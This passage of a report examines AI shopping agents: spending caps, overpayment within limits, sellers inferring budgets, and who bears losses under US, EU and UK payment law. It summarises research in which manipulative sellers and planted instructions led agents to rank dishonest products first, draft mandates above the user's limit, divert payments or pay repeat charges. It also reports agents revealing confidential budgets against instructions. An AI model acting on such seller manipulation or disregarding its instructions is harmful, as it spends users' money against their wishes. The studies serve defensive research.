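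A wallet should also limit repeated approval requests, because a user may eventually press "approve" to make them stop. The EU regulation on payment authentication requires banks to block authentication, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failed attempts. The wallet could pause the agent after three refusals in a row and let it resume only when the user opens the settings.

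## Bad purchases that stay within the limits, and who pays for them

An agent can stay under its caps, satisfy its mandate and even get the user's approval, and still waste the money. To recover it, the user has to rely on the seller's return policy, a card dispute or payment law, and most of that law predates software that can shop.

### What a check on the amount misses

Suppose a user allows up to $150 for running shoes, and the agent tells a seller that limit. The shoes normally cost $110, but the seller offers them at $149. The agent accepts because the price is under the cap, and the user overpays by $39, or 35%. A cap of $120 would limit the overcharge to $10, but it would also block a better pair at $135. Comparing the offer with the seller's public price and with other shops would catch the overcharge without blocking the better pair.

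Trials that turn into subscriptions can also stay within a cap on each charge. If a service costs $1 for the first month and $39 a month after that, the first year costs $430, but no charge exceeds a $50 cap. Limits on price increases have a similar weakness. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%. Under that rule, a $100 subscription could rise to $110, $121 and $133.10 over three renewals. A fixed maximum price, such as $120, would stop the second increase.

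A dishonest seller who can manipulate an agent can take small amounts repeatedly without reaching the cap. The office-supplies firm normally spends $760 a month under a $1,000 cap. If a supplier persuades its agent to add one unnecessary $40 order a week, monthly spending rises to about $930, which is still under the cap, and the firm loses $2,080 a year. Comparing each supplier's monthly total with previous months would reveal the change sooner than a warning based on the whole budget.

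A cap on purchases also doesn't cover the cost of running the agent. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data for financial research. Claude Fable 5.2, which gave the best answers, spent less than one cent per question on data and about $2.20 on its own processing. A user who pays for processing by usage needs a separate cap for it.

### Sellers who can work out the maximum

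In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales in which AI agents negotiated over real products, including electronics, cars and homes. They tested nine models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, as both buyers and sellers. Buyers' budgets ranged from below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price.

The share of deals in which the buyer exceeded its budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A hard cap outside the agent would have stopped these purchases, but not the overpayments within budget. Several models paid more than the retail price when they had money to spare. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, though it had been told not to unless necessary.

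Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest, or about $10 on a $110 pair of shoes. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, the result is a reason to give an agent a maximum close to the expected price.

Keeping the maximum out of the conversation may not be enough to hide it. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) reports on 720 conversations in which an agent shopped for headphones. In half of them, the agent had a confidential budget of between $50 and $500. In the rest, it had only a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student with little money or a serious audiophile. Another AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay.

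For every $1 increase in the shopper's intended maximum, the estimates rose by about $1 with the descriptions but only 21 cents with the confidential budgets. Removing the shopper's occupation and lifestyle from the transcripts barely changed the result, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices were revealing enough.

Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so other models may reveal more or less. The sellers worked from a price list, could offer discounts of up to 10% and were told to be honest, so the experiment measured what a seller could learn but did not test whether a seller would overcharge. The results still suggest that a user should give an agent a product, a size and a maximum price, and leave out personal details that the search does not require.

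### Tests of manipulated agents

AP2's signatures protect a purchase only after the agent has chosen it. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent's rankings fitted the request in ten runs with honest product information. In ten runs with information from a manipulative seller, the agent ranked that seller's product first every time, and six of the rankings clearly contradicted the user's preferences. The mandates were still valid. The user had to approve the cart in this version, so the test shows only that the agent's recommendations were biased, though an inattentive user might accept them.

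Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2, which allows purchases while the user is away. They identified 48 threats and rated eight as high risk. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant influences the agent, which drafts a mandate for up to $80, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

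The researchers used their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the demonstration shows that the failure is possible but does not measure how often it happens. They recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and refuse any amount above the limit the user originally gave. A separate $50 cap on the agent's card would also have stopped the payment, because the merchant could not have changed that cap by misleading the agent.

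In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of sales tactics in a simulated market where AI agents bought meals and home repairs from AI agents representing businesses. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

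Honest businesses could also benefit from a weakness in the agents. Every model accepted the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In the shoe example, a seller who answers quickly with $149 could beat one who answers later with $110. A simple rule outside the model, such as requiring three quotes for purchases above $100, would make the agent compare offers, though it might still choose badly.

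Newer models do better, but the differences between them remain large. In a study published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues gave 12 models research questions and 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models made real but tiny payments in the stablecoin USDC. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 of the tasks designed around dishonest sellers, while the cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed two.

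The agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price. These two tricks made up 79% of the successful scams. Ordinary software can check for both by comparing each request with earlier receipts and the price list.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. In one task with a budget of $0.024, both had already spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001 and failed the task. Opus bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Refusing a dishonest seller can therefore cost more in the short run, and a spending cap would have allowed either choice because both totals were within the budget.

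BlockRun, the company that developed the benchmark, also operates the gateway the models ran through. Each model attempted each task only once, and people may configure their agents more carefully when more money is at stake. The models' results still differ enough that a firm should retest its agent before switching to a cheaper model, and lower the caps until it has the results.

### Bad purchases with real money

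In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 of its employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic ran strange AI marketplace with agents buying and selling*. Each employee received a $100 budget, and the company promised to carry out the trades the agents agreed on, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that no person approved the deals during a run. The company ran four versions of the market, but the employees exchanged goods in only one.

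ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that one employee ended up with a duplicate snowboard, and that an agent asked to buy a gift for itself chose a bag of ping-pong balls. The budget limited the cost of such purchases but did not filter out odd ones. Asking the employee to approve the snowboard would probably have prevented that purchase.

Model quality also affected prices. Two versions of the market used both Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. Buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less on average, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Either price would have been within a buyer's $100 budget.

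Outside experiments of this kind, a Washington Post journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A $20 approval threshold would have paused the order. A rule requiring the agent to ask before adding optional fees would have caught the $3 priority charge, whatever the order total.

Total caps would have helped more in Khan's cases of runaway charges for AI model use. A $20 cap on each rolling 24-hour period would have limited the $235 loss over four days to $80. A $200 monthly cap would have prevented the largest loss, about $2,150, unless the charges spanned many months.

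### When US law treats a charge as unauthorized

US card law protects people mainly against unauthorized charges, and a charge by the user's own agent is not usually considered unauthorized. Under Regulation E, the federal rule that covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumer accounts, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person spends more than the consumer allowed.

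The rule covers people and organizations, not software. A court could treat the agent provider as the organization to which the user gave access, or it could treat the agent as the user's own tool, so that the user made the payment. Either way, the user would probably bear the cost of a misunderstood request. The exclusion suggests that a user who disconnects a faulty agent should also notify the bank, which can then treat later charges by that agent as unauthorized.

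Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for the cardholder. If a cardholder privately tells an agent to spend no more than $150 and gives it a working card, a merchant that receives an order for $157.20 has no reason to suspect a problem.

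Both rules do offer protection if a fake shop tricks an agent into revealing the card number and then uses it elsewhere, because the user never authorized the shop to make those charges. Users still have to report such charges promptly, since Regulation E can make them bear more of the loss if they delay.

The office-supplies firm has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so the firm's rights on a debit card depend largely on its contract with the bank. The $50 limit for credit cards also applies to business cards, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a firm's employees can agree different terms with the firm.

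Under Regulation Z, cardholders can also dispute goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This does not help if the agent ordered the wrong shoes and the seller delivered them as agreed. The user cannot easily argue that there was no contract either, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

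### EU and UK rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of fraud. Grossly negligent payers can lose this protection. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

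A user who signs a mandate or approves a cart has probably consented. The case is less clear when a user types an ordinary card number into an agent's chat window. The user may not have consented in the agreed form, but the bank could argue that sharing the number was grossly negligent.

Another refund right in the directive might cover purchases made by agents. It applies when the payer authorized a payment through the seller without fixing the exact amount, and the final amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to claim. A user who signed an open mandate for up to $150 could argue that a $149 charge for a $110 pair of shoes meets both conditions. The bank could reply that the user expected to pay up to $150, or that the agent fixed the exact amount when it signed the closed mandate. The directive does not address agents, so a court would have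 to decide.

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 largely follow the directive. British credit-card users also have a claim against the card issuer under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act when the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. Section 75 covers items priced above £100 and up to £30,000.

Consumer law is more useful when the agent chose badly. In the EU and the UK, shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Exceptions include perishable food and hotel bookings for specific dates. US federal law has no general right like this for online purchases, so American shoppers depend on the store's return policy.

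The table shows who would usually bear the loss from a bad purchase on a consumer's credit card. The entries for agents' mistakes are interpretations of rules written for people.

| What went wrong | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a card number stolen from the agent | Issuer or merchant, apart from up to $50 | Bank or merchant, apart from a small amount, unless the user was grossly negligent |
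| The seller never delivers | Seller, if the user disputes the charge in time | Seller, if the user's claim or dispute succeeds |
| The agent orders the wrong size | User, unless the store accepts a return | User can usually cancel within 14 days |
| The seller charges $149 for $110 shoes | User, unless the store accepts a return | User can usually cancel within 14 days |
| The agent books the wrong non-refundable hotel | User | User |

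### Card disputes and promises to cover errors

Visa and Mastercard also have dispute rules that let an issuer reclaim money from the merchant's side. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived, goods that did not match their description and subscriptions the customer had cancelled. If the agent misunderstood the customer's request but the merchant delivered what the agent ordered, none of these grounds applies. The merchant can produce the order and proof of delivery, and it would be unfair to make it pay for a mistake it could not see.

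The agent provider is better placed than the user to prevent bad purchases within the limits, but the user's contract may leave the user to bear the loss. Robinhood's agent card, for example, makes cardholders solely responsible for their agents' transactions. Visa's and Mastercard's "zero liability" promises do not cover these losses, because they apply only to unauthorized charges.

An issuer or agent provider could promise to refund agent errors, but the wording would determine which ones. A promise to cover "unauthorized agent purchases" might exclude the $149 shoes. If the promise covered purchases "contrary to your instructions", a refund would depend on what the user could prove about the instructions. The company making the promise would also need a spending cap to estimate its costs. A working $300 monthly cap would limit its risk to about $300 per user each month.

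### How a signed mandate can help or hurt

A mandate helps the user when a merchant departs from it. If the user signed a mandate for one pair of size 9 shoes at up to $200, and the merchant's signed receipt shows size 6, the two documents support the user's claim without relying on anyone's memory. A mandate for a single payment would also be good evidence against a merchant that claims the user agreed to a subscription.

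AP2 sets out how to check the documents in a dispute. The checker recomputes the hash of the cart, confirms that the payment belongs to that cart and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything matches, the parties can use the contents as evidence of what the user and the companies saw. AP2 does not specify who should pay or how long anyone must keep the records.

The mandate works against the user when the agent has written the wrong terms in it. In the camera example, the user set a $50 limit but signed a mandate for $80. The merchant can present a valid signature for $80, while the $50 limit appears only in the user's conversation with the agent, which AP2 does not sign. Users should keep the original request, and agent providers should store it with the mandate. Even then, a bank might reasonably give more weight to the amount the user approved on screen.

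Aviv and colleagues found further gaps in the evidence. A signature proves that someone used the key, but not that its owner understood or approved the purchase. AP2 may also lack a record of how the user gave consent, and privacy rules could require companies to delete personal data that would be evidence in a later dispute. On a marketplace, the documents may name only the marketplace, not the seller who set the terms.

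With long-running permissions, it also matters when the customer changed the limit. Subscription Insider describes a customer who lets an agent reorder dog food for up to $80 a month. If the customer lowers the limit to $50 on 10 June and the agent spends $75 on 11 June, the original mandate still shows $80. The customer needs a dated record of the change and proof that the company checking the payment had received it. EMVCo's proposed shared record of users' instructions could provide both if card networks and banks adopt it.

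### Whether the law requires a spending limit

The US card rules and the EU and UK payment laws described above do not require a cap on an agent's spending, though the EU directive lets payers and banks agree on spending limits. The Market Access Rule binds only brokers, the OCC's framework creates no new duties, and EMVCo's draft imposes none on subscription merchants.

Some payment rules require a person to take part in purchases above a set amount, whether or not an agent makes them. India, for example, requires an additional check on recurring payments above ₹15,000. As of December 2026, US federal, EU and UK payment rules let users and the companies that serve them choose the cap. Legislators, especially in US states, are also writing new rules on AI, so a firm that operates in several places should check for local duties.
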